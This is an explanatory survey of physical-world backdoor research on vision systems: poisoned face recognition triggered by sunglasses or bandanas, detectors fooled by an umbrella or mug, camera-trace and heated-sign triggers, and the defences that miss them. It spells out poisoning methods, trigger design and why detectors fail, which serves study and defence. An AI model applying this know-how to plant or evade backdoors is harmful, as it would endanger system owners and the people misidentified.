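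A backdoor can also support a false claim. The usual check, as *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) defines it for marked datasets, tests only whether a model reacts to a given trigger, not who planted the reaction. The commitments from 2018 help because they establish when a claim was made, but GuardVLA's published procedure does not include them.

The objection is much stronger for photographs. In Chen and colleagues' editor, the input picture alone triggers the response, and the person using the editor gets no explanation. Anyone who can write the mark could add it to other people's pictures and stop the editor from working on them. The developer could also use the same training to make the editor return a misleading picture instead of the fixed one.

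An online editing service could more simply run a separate watermark decoder on each picture before editing, as Google does when it checks for SynthID, and tell the user why it refused an edit. The service could train this decoder on cropped and blurred examples and update it without retraining the editor. The built-in response has an advantage only when people download the model and run it themselves, because they could delete a separate check. Even then, its value is uncertain because Chen and colleagues did not test whether the response survives further training.

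## Everyday objects as triggers

An attacker who uses a hidden pattern as a trigger usually has to add it to the picture file before the network receives it. This is easy for someone uploading a picture to an editing service, but much harder for someone standing in front of a door camera, which sends its pictures straight to the network. A printed pattern would work if it survived being photographed, but ISSBA's patterns mostly did not. An ordinary object, such as a pair of sunglasses, can also work as the trigger, because the camera photographs it along with the wearer. The attacker still has to get mislabelled photographs into the training data beforehand.

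### Seven objects on ten faces

In the first tests, reported in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues photographed five friends in sunglasses and in reading glasses, from five angles each. With sunglasses, two of the friends set off the backdoor in every photograph after the researchers added 40 poisoned examples to the training data. The other three did not do so every time even with 200 examples, and reading glasses worked less well. With only five photographs per person and object, a single failure lowers that person's success rate by 20 percentage points.

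*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020, revised 2021) reports a much larger test at the University of Chicago. The researchers used a phone to photograph ten volunteers indoors and outdoors. Of the 3,205 photographs, 535 show a volunteer without a trigger object and 2,670 show a volunteer wearing one. The seven objects were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, a piece of white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings.

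The researchers took three networks already trained to recognise faces and retrained the last two layers of each to identify the ten volunteers. In the main test the poisoning rate was 25%. Each poisoned photograph showed someone wearing the object but was labelled with the name of the person the attacker wanted to impersonate. They repeated the test with each volunteer as the person impersonated and averaged the results. The table gives the attack success rate on each network and the lowest clean accuracy among the three.

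| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet | Lowest clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% | 94% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% | 63% |

Networks without a backdoor scored 10% on the same measure, probably because one test photograph in ten showed the person the attacker had chosen. These networks identified at least 99% of people correctly in ordinary photographs. Sunglasses were the best trigger overall because they worked almost every time and barely changed the network's results for everyone else.

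Wenger and colleagues also used a different phone to film volunteers wearing the bandana in a place that did not appear in the training photographs. Software cropped the faces from the video and passed them to the network, and the attack success rate was 95%.

### Why the earrings failed

Heat maps suggested that the earrings failed because of their position. Even the network with the earring backdoor relied mainly on the middle of the face, and earrings hang at its edge. Size does not explain the failure, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well.

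To test this, the researchers moved the earrings to the middle of the face with editing software, and moved the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck. They then trained new networks for each position. The table shows the results for two of the three networks.

| Object and network | Attack success, on the face | Attack success, off the face | Clean accuracy, on the face | Clean accuracy, off the face |
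|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings, VGG16 | 99% | 69% | 100% | 91% |
| Bandana, VGG16 | 98% | 72% | 100% | 93% |
| Sunglasses, VGG16 | 99% | 81% | 100% | 90% |
| Earrings, DenseNet | 100% | 86% | 93% | 63% |
| Bandana, DenseNet | 98% | 95% | 94% | 64% |
| Sunglasses, DenseNet | 95% | 100% | 98% | 82% |

On VGG16, every object worked much better on the face than off it. On DenseNet, sunglasses at the neck had a success rate of 100%, but clean accuracy fell. Wenger and colleagues found that networks with off-face triggers also tend to give the attacker's label to ordinary photographs. They suggest that such a network learns some feature of the faces in the poisoned photographs instead of the object. If so, the sunglasses don't account for all of the success rate at the neck.

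How much position matters may also depend on the training method. The researchers left most layers of each network unchanged, and those layers had been trained on face pictures in which the area around the face does little to identify the person. A network trained from scratch on the poisoned photographs might learn to use earrings as a trigger.

### Why objects survive the camera

The bandana still worked in a new place and with a new camera, partly because it covers a large area in strong colours, so blur and compression leave most of it intact. Both the bandana and the sunglasses kept working when Wenger and colleagues blurred the test photographs, compressed them or added noise with a standard deviation of up to 60 grey levels, even where these changes noticeably lowered the network's ordinary accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, noise of up to 28 levels disabled almost every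 invisible trigger.

The training photographs were also varied. They were taken with a real camera, at slightly different angles and in different light, and software then mirrored them, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 10%. This variation serves some of the same purpose as StegaStamp's distortion layer, because the network learns to recognize the trigger in many versions.

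The backdoor can also be trained without photographs of people wearing the object. In a further experiment, the researchers photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background and pasted them onto clean face photographs for training. Real sunglasses and a real bandana then triggered the backdoor about as often as pasted ones. Real flowers had also triggered the backdoor in Wang and colleagues' network, though less reliably, after training with only generated flowers.

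An easily visible trigger can still fail, as Wang and colleagues' black-and-white grid did on paper. Sunglasses may have a further advantage because a face-recognition network's training images probably included them, so the network already has features that respond to them. Wenger and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why the objects were hard to detect.

### When the wrong object sets off the backdoor

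A bandana is more likely than a hidden pattern to set off a backdoor by accident, because many people own bandanas. Wenger and colleagues also photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, including headbands, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The system's owner would soon suspect a problem after noticing that it identified everyone in a headband as the same person.

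The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The same 26 accessories set it off about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. The researchers traced this to three volunteers who wore ordinary glasses in the clean photographs, from which the network had learned not to assign the attacker's label because of glasses alone. When they removed those three people from the training data and retrained the network, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

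A trigger's specificity therefore depends on what else is in the training data. An attacker can add correctly labelled photographs of similar objects. For the bandana backdoor, this greatly reduced false responses but did not eliminate them.

### How much control the attacker needs

The conditions in the Chicago experiments favoured the attacker. The networks only had to tell ten people apart, and the researchers retrained only the networks' last layers. To work reliably, the attack needed 15% to 25% of the training photographs to be poisoned. That is only roughly 75 to 145 poisoned photographs alongside about 428 clean ones, but they would be hard to miss in such a small collection.

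Other results make some of these limits less serious. In a further test, the researchers added 65 public figures to their ten volunteers and let the attacker poison only the volunteers' photographs. The attack success rate was 97% or higher with sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos, but fell to 85% with the dots and 68% with white tape. With up to 500 people in the data, the rate stayed above 95% for the sunglasses and the bandana. The attack can also work with a much smaller share of poisoned photographs. The 2017 study used 200 poisoned examples among some 600,000 training photographs, or about 0.03%, although the results with real glasses were less consistent.

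The Chicago results are less certain for objects other than faces. The researchers reported a success rate of about 90% with a yellow smiley sticker on nine kinds of everyday object, such as mugs and backpacks. However, they took the pictures with the sticker themselves and used ImageNet for the clean ones, so the network could have learned to recognise their photographs rather than the sticker.

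Two years later, a team including some of the same researchers searched two large public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that often appear beside other things, such as jeans, chairs and wheels (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022, *Natural Backdoor Datasets*). They could create a backdoor by changing only the labels on such photographs. With three triggers from Open Images, the attack success rate averaged 68%, and clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. The attack was much weaker than the one using sunglasses on faces, perhaps because jeans vary more than one particular pair of sunglasses and may appear anywhere in a picture.

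In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues similarly describe real objects as highly effective triggers in many conditions but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

### Four defences that missed the objects

Both groups of experiments included the same four defences. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, had already performed poorly against ISSBA. The other two are Activation Clustering, which groups the training pictures by the activity they cause inside the network, and Spectral Signatures, which flags pictures whose activity is statistically unusual. The table gives the share of backdoored networks that Neural Cleanse detected and the share of poisoned or triggered pictures that the other three found.

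| Defence | Six objects on faces, 2020 | Objects in public collections, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0% to 60% | 16% |
| Activation Clustering | 41% to 54% | 10% |
| Spectral Signatures | 41% to 45% | 65% |
| STRIP | 11% to 41% | 4% |

Neural Cleanse searches for unusually small triggers. It detected 60% of the backdoors that used small dots but none of those that used a bandana, which covers much of the face. It also missed every tattoo backdoor, so the size of the object cannot fully explain the failures.

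Activation Clustering relies on pictures with the trigger activating different neurons from clean ones. With real objects as triggers, the activity overlapped heavily, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86 (1 is a perfect match). The method also did worse than random flagging, because it wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean photographs, a larger share than of the poisoned ones.

Spectral Signatures relies on much the same assumption. Even in the later study, where it caught 65% of the poisoned pictures, enough remained to preserve the backdoor. After the researchers removed the flagged pictures and retrained the model, attack success fell by only 4% on average. In the face study it fell by less than 2%.

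STRIP overlays other images on a picture and depends on the trigger staying visible under them. Sunglasses fade into the mixture, so the model's answers vary as they would for an ordinary picture. In the face study, the researchers had set STRIP so that it would wrongly flag 5% of clean pictures.

The high poisoning rate may also have weakened two of these defences, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures. At 25%, about 143 of the training photographs with the target's name were poisoned and only about 43 were genuine, so a method that looks for unusual pictures under that name may pick out the genuine ones. The results therefore do not show how well the two defences would find a few poisoned photographs of real objects among many clean ones.

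Most later defences have not been tested this way. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, found that the vast majority tested only outdated attacks in which the attacker also changes the labels. The Chicago attack changes labels too, so it differs from the attacks in these tests mainly in its triggers, which in most studies are digital patterns rather than physical objects.

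### An umbrella and a mug

More recent work has moved from faces to object detectors, where the trigger can appear anywhere in a scene. An early example, *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022), used clothing as a trigger that hides its wearer from the detector. The researchers filmed 19 videos in real scenes, about 11,800 frames, and found that the effect persisted as people moved, turned and walked through different light.

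*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses an arrangement of objects as its trigger, instead of an object's appearance: a person holding an umbrella overhead. The box that the detector draws around the umbrella has to cover the top of the person's box and extend past it on both sides. Any umbrella works, whatever its colour. In one version of the attack the detector labels the person a stop sign, and in the other it does not report the person at all.

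They tested two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, on nine videos filmed with an iPhone 13. In six of the videos, the person held the umbrella steadily overhead. The light in these six ranged from a dim corridor to strong sun and the distance from 1 to 17 metres, and in one video the person turned all the way round. Average success was between 98.8% and 99.7%, depending on the detector and the version of the attack, and the lowest figure for any video was 95.7%. In the other three videos, the person moved the umbrella about, and the researchers swapped in a second person and a second umbrella. Success ranged from 91.9% to 99.4%.

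Those three videos also contain frames in which the umbrella was not overhead, a comparison that Wang and colleagues' detector test lacked. On average, the backdoor responded to between 0.5% and 3.9% of these frames. The highest figure was 11%, in the video with the second umbrella, and most of the errors came from frames in which the umbrella was almost in the trigger position.

The test was smaller than its total of about 17,100 frames suggests. At 60 frames per second, that is less than five minutes of video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The results are convincing for two people and two umbrellas in a handful of places, but they are weaker evidence about a crowded street, where people partly hide one another.

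Zhao and colleagues report that three defences also failed against the umbrella. One of them, Detector Cleanse, pastes features of other objects into each box and checks whether the answer changes in an unusual way. It flagged 5 of 30 triggered examples when the attack changed labels and 1 of 30 when it made people vanish. Pasting something into the scene can break up the arrangement of person and umbrella, so the trigger disappears during the check. The researchers argue that another defence, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, cannot work, but they report no detection rate for it.

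An umbrella is also a risky trigger for the attacker, because hundreds of strangers would set off the backdoor on a rainy day. Standard tests would probably not reveal it, since the detector's average precision on ordinary pictures fell by at most 0.9 percentage points, but a city that tried out the detector in the rain would notice at once.

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) use a mug as the trigger and describe the attack as practical for real-world systems. They photographed the mug from several angles, then digitally pasted the pictures into photographs from a standard collection. They report no test in which a camera filmed the mug in a scene.

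Their results are still useful evidence about position. With the mug in the top left corner, the attack success rate averaged 94.2% over six versions. When they moved the mug across the picture in steps of 50 pixels, showing a different side at random, the average was 91.4%. A conventional patch that was always in one corner during training had a success rate of 94.4% in that corner but only 20.5% across the whole picture. This matches the 2021 experiments with shifted squares.

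A pasted mug has no shadow, reflections from the room or hand around its handle, and the editing software determines how sharp its edges are. The attack may well work with a real mug, as pasted sunglasses did in Chicago, but Liu and colleagues have not shown this. They also do not report whether other people's mugs trigger it.

### Searching a network for its trigger object

A defender who suspects a backdoor could paste objects one at a time onto clean photographs and check whether the network's answer changes. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) describe a faster method in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*. They released the paper in June 2025 but had presented the method at a conference in 2021, so the method is not a response to the newer attacks.

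The method first looks for any pattern v that makes the network f give a chosen label t to clean photographs. It does this by minimising the average, over clean photographs x, of

L(f(x + v), t) + λ₁ TV(v) + λ₂ ‖v‖₁.

The first term is small when the network gives the label t. The second penalises patterns with many edges, and the third penalises patterns that change a lot of the picture. The λ values set the weight of each penalty. The resulting pattern is usually a coloured smudge, such as a greenish band across the eyes.

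Software then compares the smudge with pictures of real accessories, finds the position and size at which each accessory best fits the smudge, and pastes the accessory there on clean faces. It ranks the accessories by how often they produce the label t. Matching against the smudge avoids trying every position and size.

Raj and colleagues tested the method on 50 networks, each with a different trigger, such as a red hat or green sunglasses. The method's five best candidates included an object of the right kind and colour in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for the brute-force search. With 101 unrelated objects added to the list, the method's rate fell to 68% and brute force's to 38%. When the trigger was a combination of two objects, the method was right in 20% of cases and brute force in none.

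The defender needs access to the network itself, not just its outputs, as well as a set of clean face photographs (the researchers used 200) and a list of candidate objects that includes something like the real trigger. The defender does not need any poisoned photographs. The main weakness is the list, because a collection of hats, masks and glasses would not include a face tattoo, and no list of single objects could include an umbrella held in a particular position. Newer attacks on face recognition can be subtler. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes one that uses make-up as its trigger and proposes using vision-language models to look for such natural-looking triggers.

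Detecting a backdoor is harder than identifying the object that triggers it. In a test on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, the method detected 94% of the backdoored ones but flagged half of the clean ones. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct. Raj and colleagues suggest that some false alarms reveal real weaknesses, where an object fools the network although nobody planted a backdoor. They added all their triggers digitally, so the method's accuracy on a network that responds to real sunglasses is unknown.

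Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, judge that working backwards to the trigger was arguably the most successful way to detect backdoors in the programme's competitions. However, this approach needs a lot of computing power, and methods that worked on one kind of AI often failed on another. Removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still unsolved.

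### The record of real incidents

There is no publicly documented case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a deployed system and triggering it with a physical object, though some surveys suggest otherwise. *Deep Learning Model Security* (2024) lists glasses that fool face recognition and stickers on road signs as "real-world examples", but these were demonstrations by researchers. Reese and colleagues call the threat real, but the example in their summary, a poisoned system for detecting network intruders, is hypothetical.

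Attackers may have easier options than a backdoor. To get through a door, for example, it is usually simpler to use a stolen badge. A backdoor requires the attacker to have access to the training data or the model well before the attack, and to choose the trigger object at that stage.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, though, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary mistake. If a camera mistook a visitor in sunglasses for an employee, the owner would probably blame the sunglasses. Even a repeatable error would not prove an attack. Reese and colleagues found that networks often develop trigger-like weaknesses on their own by learning misleading shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. To show that someone planted the response, an investigator would need further evidence, such as mislabelled photographs in the training data.

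## Triggers that a sensor records and people miss: heat and camera traces

Some triggers give a sensor a strong signal that people don't notice, unlike sunglasses or an umbrella, which people can also see. The signal either lies outside human sight or arises inside the camera. Researchers have built some backdoors that respond to the temperature of a sign and others that respond to the phone that took the picture.

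Heat and camera traces avoid the problem that ISSBA had when its images were printed. Its hidden pattern had to be faint because people see the same colours that the camera records. Heat can be a strong signal and still be invisible to people. The phone adds a camera trace as it takes and processes the photograph, after any printing, so only later changes to the file can damage the trace.

### What a phone leaves in its photographs

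Each point on a phone's sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring points, so two thirds of the colour values in a photograph are estimates. Phones estimate them in different ways, which leave slightly different relationships between neighbouring pixels, especially along edges. Phones also differ in their lenses, white balance and JPEG compression.

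The sensor adds a pattern of its own, because some points are slightly more sensitive than others. *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (2019) gives the usual simplified model:

I = I₀ + I₀K + Γ,

where I is the recorded brightness, I₀ is the brightness without noise, K is the sensitivity error at that point, and Γ is all other noise. If K is 0.01, the error is two grey levels where the true value is 200, but only 0.1 where it is 10. The pattern therefore almost disappears in dark areas.

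According to *Beyond PRNU* (2021), traces of the lens and the colour estimates can identify only a camera's model, while the sensor's pattern can identify an individual device.

### A backdoor set off by one phone

*Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses camera traces as a trigger. Its network labels objects correctly in photographs from nine phones, but gives the attacker's label to photographs from a tenth. The attacker changes the labels on the tenth phone's training photographs but not the pixels.

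The ten phones were all different models. Each took 200 photographs of each of ten kinds of object, making 20,000, half for training and half for testing. Each phone also took 150 photographs of other objects, bringing the total to 21,500. Software cropped every photograph to the object.

Changing the labels is not enough to plant this backdoor reliably, because an ordinary network pays more attention to the object than to faint camera traces. Guo and colleagues therefore trained in three steps:

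1. A first network learned to distinguish the trigger phone's photographs from the others.
2. A second network, the teacher, combined the trace-detecting part of the first with filters that bring out edges. It learned to recognise objects and to respond to the trigger phone.
3. An ordinary network, the student, learned from the same photographs, with an added penalty when its internal features differed from the teacher's.

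The victim receives only the student, which has a standard design. The attacker needs full control of training, whereas ISSBA's attacker only has to alter some of the data.

The table shows averages over five training runs. The success rates come from 1,000 photographs of familiar objects and 150 of unfamiliar ones, all taken with the trigger phone.

| Network | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success, familiar objects | Attack success, unfamiliar objects |
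|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.6% | 91.6% | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.2% | 92.2% | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| VGG-11 | 91.7% | 90.3% | 90.7% | 95.1% |

The results on unfamiliar objects suggest that the networks had not simply memorised particular objects, but Guo and colleagues do not report how often the networks gave the attacker's label to unfamiliar objects photographed with the other nine phones. For familiar objects, the clean accuracy shows that they did so in fewer than 10% of cases.

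They also trained networks on ISSBA's pictures with simulated changes such as mirroring, rotation and colour shifts, and ISSBA's success rate on familiar objects was at least 99% on all four networks. This fits the idea that varied training makes hidden triggers sturdier, but nobody printed these pictures.

### One handset or every phone of that model?

Each phone was a different model, so it is unclear from the experiment whether the networks recognised an individual handset or its model. The model is more likely, because the software cropped objects from different parts of the photographs. A sensor's pattern is fixed in place, so it would rarely line up from one crop to the next, whereas the method for estimating missing colours leaves similar traces across the whole photograph. If the networks learned the model, every customer with that phone model would set off the backdoor.

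The networks might also have learned something about how each phone's photographs were taken, such as the lighting. Testing a second phone of the same model on the same scenes would help separate these explanations.

Guo and colleagues report no test of compression or resizing. Their photographs were JPEG files, so the trace survived the phone's own compression, and that compression may be part of the trace. But websites and messaging apps often shrink photographs and compress them again. Shrinking mixes neighbouring pixels, which could easily weaken a trace made of small relationships between them. *Beyond PRNU* notes that simple smoothing can remove the sensor's pattern. A camera trace may therefore avoid the damage done by printing but still be lost when the photograph is uploaded.

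The trigger also suits only systems that let the attacker choose the camera, such as an app that accepts pictures from any phone. A door camera puts the same trace in every picture, so the attacker would have to replace the camera.

### A sign whose temperature is the trigger

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off, so a detector can use their images to find people and cars in the dark. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) uses a heated signboard to trigger a backdoor in such a detector. A passer-by sees an ordinary sign, but in the thermal image the sign's shade of grey depends on its temperature.

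The study describes two kinds of attack. In an object-affecting attack, the trigger changes the detector's output only for the object that carries it. In a range-affecting attack, the trigger changes the output for objects within a set number of pixels of it. Both can make the detector mislabel an object, such as labeling a car as a person, or miss it altogether.

The trigger's temperature, which a thermal image shows as a shade of grey, can also control the backdoor. In one demonstration on image files, the backdoor responded only when the trigger was in the darkest quarter of the grey scale. In another, a black trigger affected objects within 80 pixels and a white one affected objects within 160 pixels.

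With 20% of the training images poisoned, a trigger one fifth as wide and tall as the object had a 97.9% attack success rate on image files. The detector's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.6 percentage points for people and 3.4 for cars. A trigger with half that width and height worked just as often, but accuracy fell by 36 points for people and 20 for cars, perhaps because small warm patches are common in ordinary scenes.

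The researchers then tested the heated sign with a real thermal camera in a car park and at a traffic intersection. They varied the sign's temperature and the attack's radius, and the highest success rate was 98.4%. A trigger that people can't see can therefore work outdoors.

The tests leave its dependence on weather and distance largely open. The air temperature was 30 °C or 32 °C, and the researchers did not vary the distance to the camera systematically. The way thermal pictures are made suggests that the surroundings matter. In nearly all the images the researchers used, the coldest point was black (0) and the hottest was white (255). If the shades in between are evenly spaced, an object at temperature T has the grey level

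255 × (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min).

Suppose a sign at 50 °C has a grey level of 191 in a scene that ranges from 20 °C to 60 °C. If a car with an exhaust at 140 °C then drives into view, the sign's grey level drops to 64, although its temperature has not changed. A backdoor trained on a light grey sign might no longer respond. The researchers tested networks trained on one grey level with triggers of another, and recommend choosing levels for which the backdoor still responds reliably.

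When the camera is farther away, the sign appears smaller in the picture and a radius of 150 pixels covers more of the street. The study's tests of trigger size do not establish how distance affects success, because the researchers trained a separate detector for each size.

Standard repair methods worked poorly. Removing 95% of the neurons in the detector's last four layers left the attack's success rate at about 95%. Removing neurons and then retraining on clean images cut the rate to between 9% and 65%, but accuracy at detecting people also fell, from 78% to 27% or less.

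### Glowing ink and flickering lamps

*FIGhost* marks a sign with ink that is transparent in ordinary light and glows red under an ultraviolet lamp. People can see the glow too, so the trigger is hidden only until someone turns on the lamp. In 104 photographs taken from five metres, the attack success rate was at least 94% for two object detectors and two vision-language models. The rate fell sharply beyond 20 metres, where the sign became too small in the picture. JPEG compression had little effect because the trigger was a large red heart rather than a faint pattern.

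A lamp can also carry a hidden signal by flickering too fast for people to see. Most phone cameras record a picture line by line, so lines recorded while the lamp is on come out brighter than those recorded while it is off. If the camera records 75,000 lines a second and the lamp flickers 300 times a second, each on-off cycle spans 250 lines, and a 3,000-line picture contains 12 bright and 12 dark stripes.

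Li, Wang and colleagues used such stripes against face recognition in *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020). The victim registers under the lamp, and the attacker later stands under a similar lamp to impersonate the victim. Coloured stripes worked in 82% to 89% of simulated attempts. In tests with five people and two real phones, the success rate was only 10% to 40%, even with three tries. In one set-up, it was 20% with the lamp one metre from the camera, and the attack failed at 1.5 metres.

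### Infrared light that fools an ordinary model

An invisible signal can work without a backdoor. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) placed a spinning display of near-infrared lights in front of traffic signs. Near-infrared light lies just beyond visible red, and many camera sensors respond to it. People could not see the light, but a camera without an infrared filter recorded a bright shape over the sign.

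The attack fooled most of the 12 unpoisoned models at some distances. It generally worked better at 10 to 20 metres than at five, and it needed fairly dim conditions. In footage from a slowly moving car, the models misread 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the model and the run. With the lights off, the models read almost all the signs correctly.

If a bright infrared shape makes a poisoned model misread a sign, the shape may simply have obscured the sign. Researchers need to show the same shape to an unpoisoned model to measure how much the backdoor adds to the errors.

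### What a defender can do at the sensor

Blocking the signal before it reaches the sensor has the strongest experimental support. When Kühr and colleagues added a near-infrared filter to the same type of sensor, the attack success rate on two models fell from 100% to zero. However, *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) warns that such filters would significantly impair cameras at night. It also tested infrared-absorbing film on the signs themselves, but the film made them much harder to recognise in daylight.

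Filters do not stop the other triggers in this section. A thermal camera forms its image from heat, so a filter can't block heat without blocking the image too. Fluorescent ink glows in visible red, which an ordinary camera needs to record. Much of a camera trace forms after light has passed through any filter.

A camera that needs infrared light can instead check for signs of an attack. On the sensor that Kühr and colleagues used, the lights left a magenta tint around overexposed areas. Their software detected between 55% and 99% of attacks, depending on the test, and raised two false alarms in about 27,000 ordinary images. The software would need adjusting for other sensors, which may record infrared light as a different colour.

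Software can also try to clean the picture. Li and colleagues removed stripes from face images, which reduced the success rate of coloured stripes in one simulated test from 82% to 53%. The success rate for genuine users also fell, from 92% to 89%. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Camera Trace Erasing*, trained a network to remove camera traces while preserving the picture's content. This might disable a camera-trace backdoor, but they designed it to expose weaknesses in forensic methods and did not test it against such a backdoor.

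Comparing sensors is promising but has less evidence behind it. A heated sign that hides a car from a thermal detector should not affect a separate model that uses an ordinary camera, so a system could raise an alarm when the two models disagree. None of these studies tested such a system. It would also be least useful in the dark, when the ordinary camera may miss the car anyway.

Before using a model, a buyer could test it for camera-trace triggers by photographing the same objects with several phones and comparing the labels it gives. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the backdoored networks correctly labelled about 90% of photographs from nine phones and gave nearly all photographs from the tenth the same label. A few dozen photographs would reveal a difference that large, provided some came from the phone that triggers the backdoor.

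*StepTrigger* (2026) describes a backdoor in walking robots that responds to the pattern of contact between the robot's feet and the ground. That pattern appears in the pressure readings, so a defence that checks only camera images may miss it.
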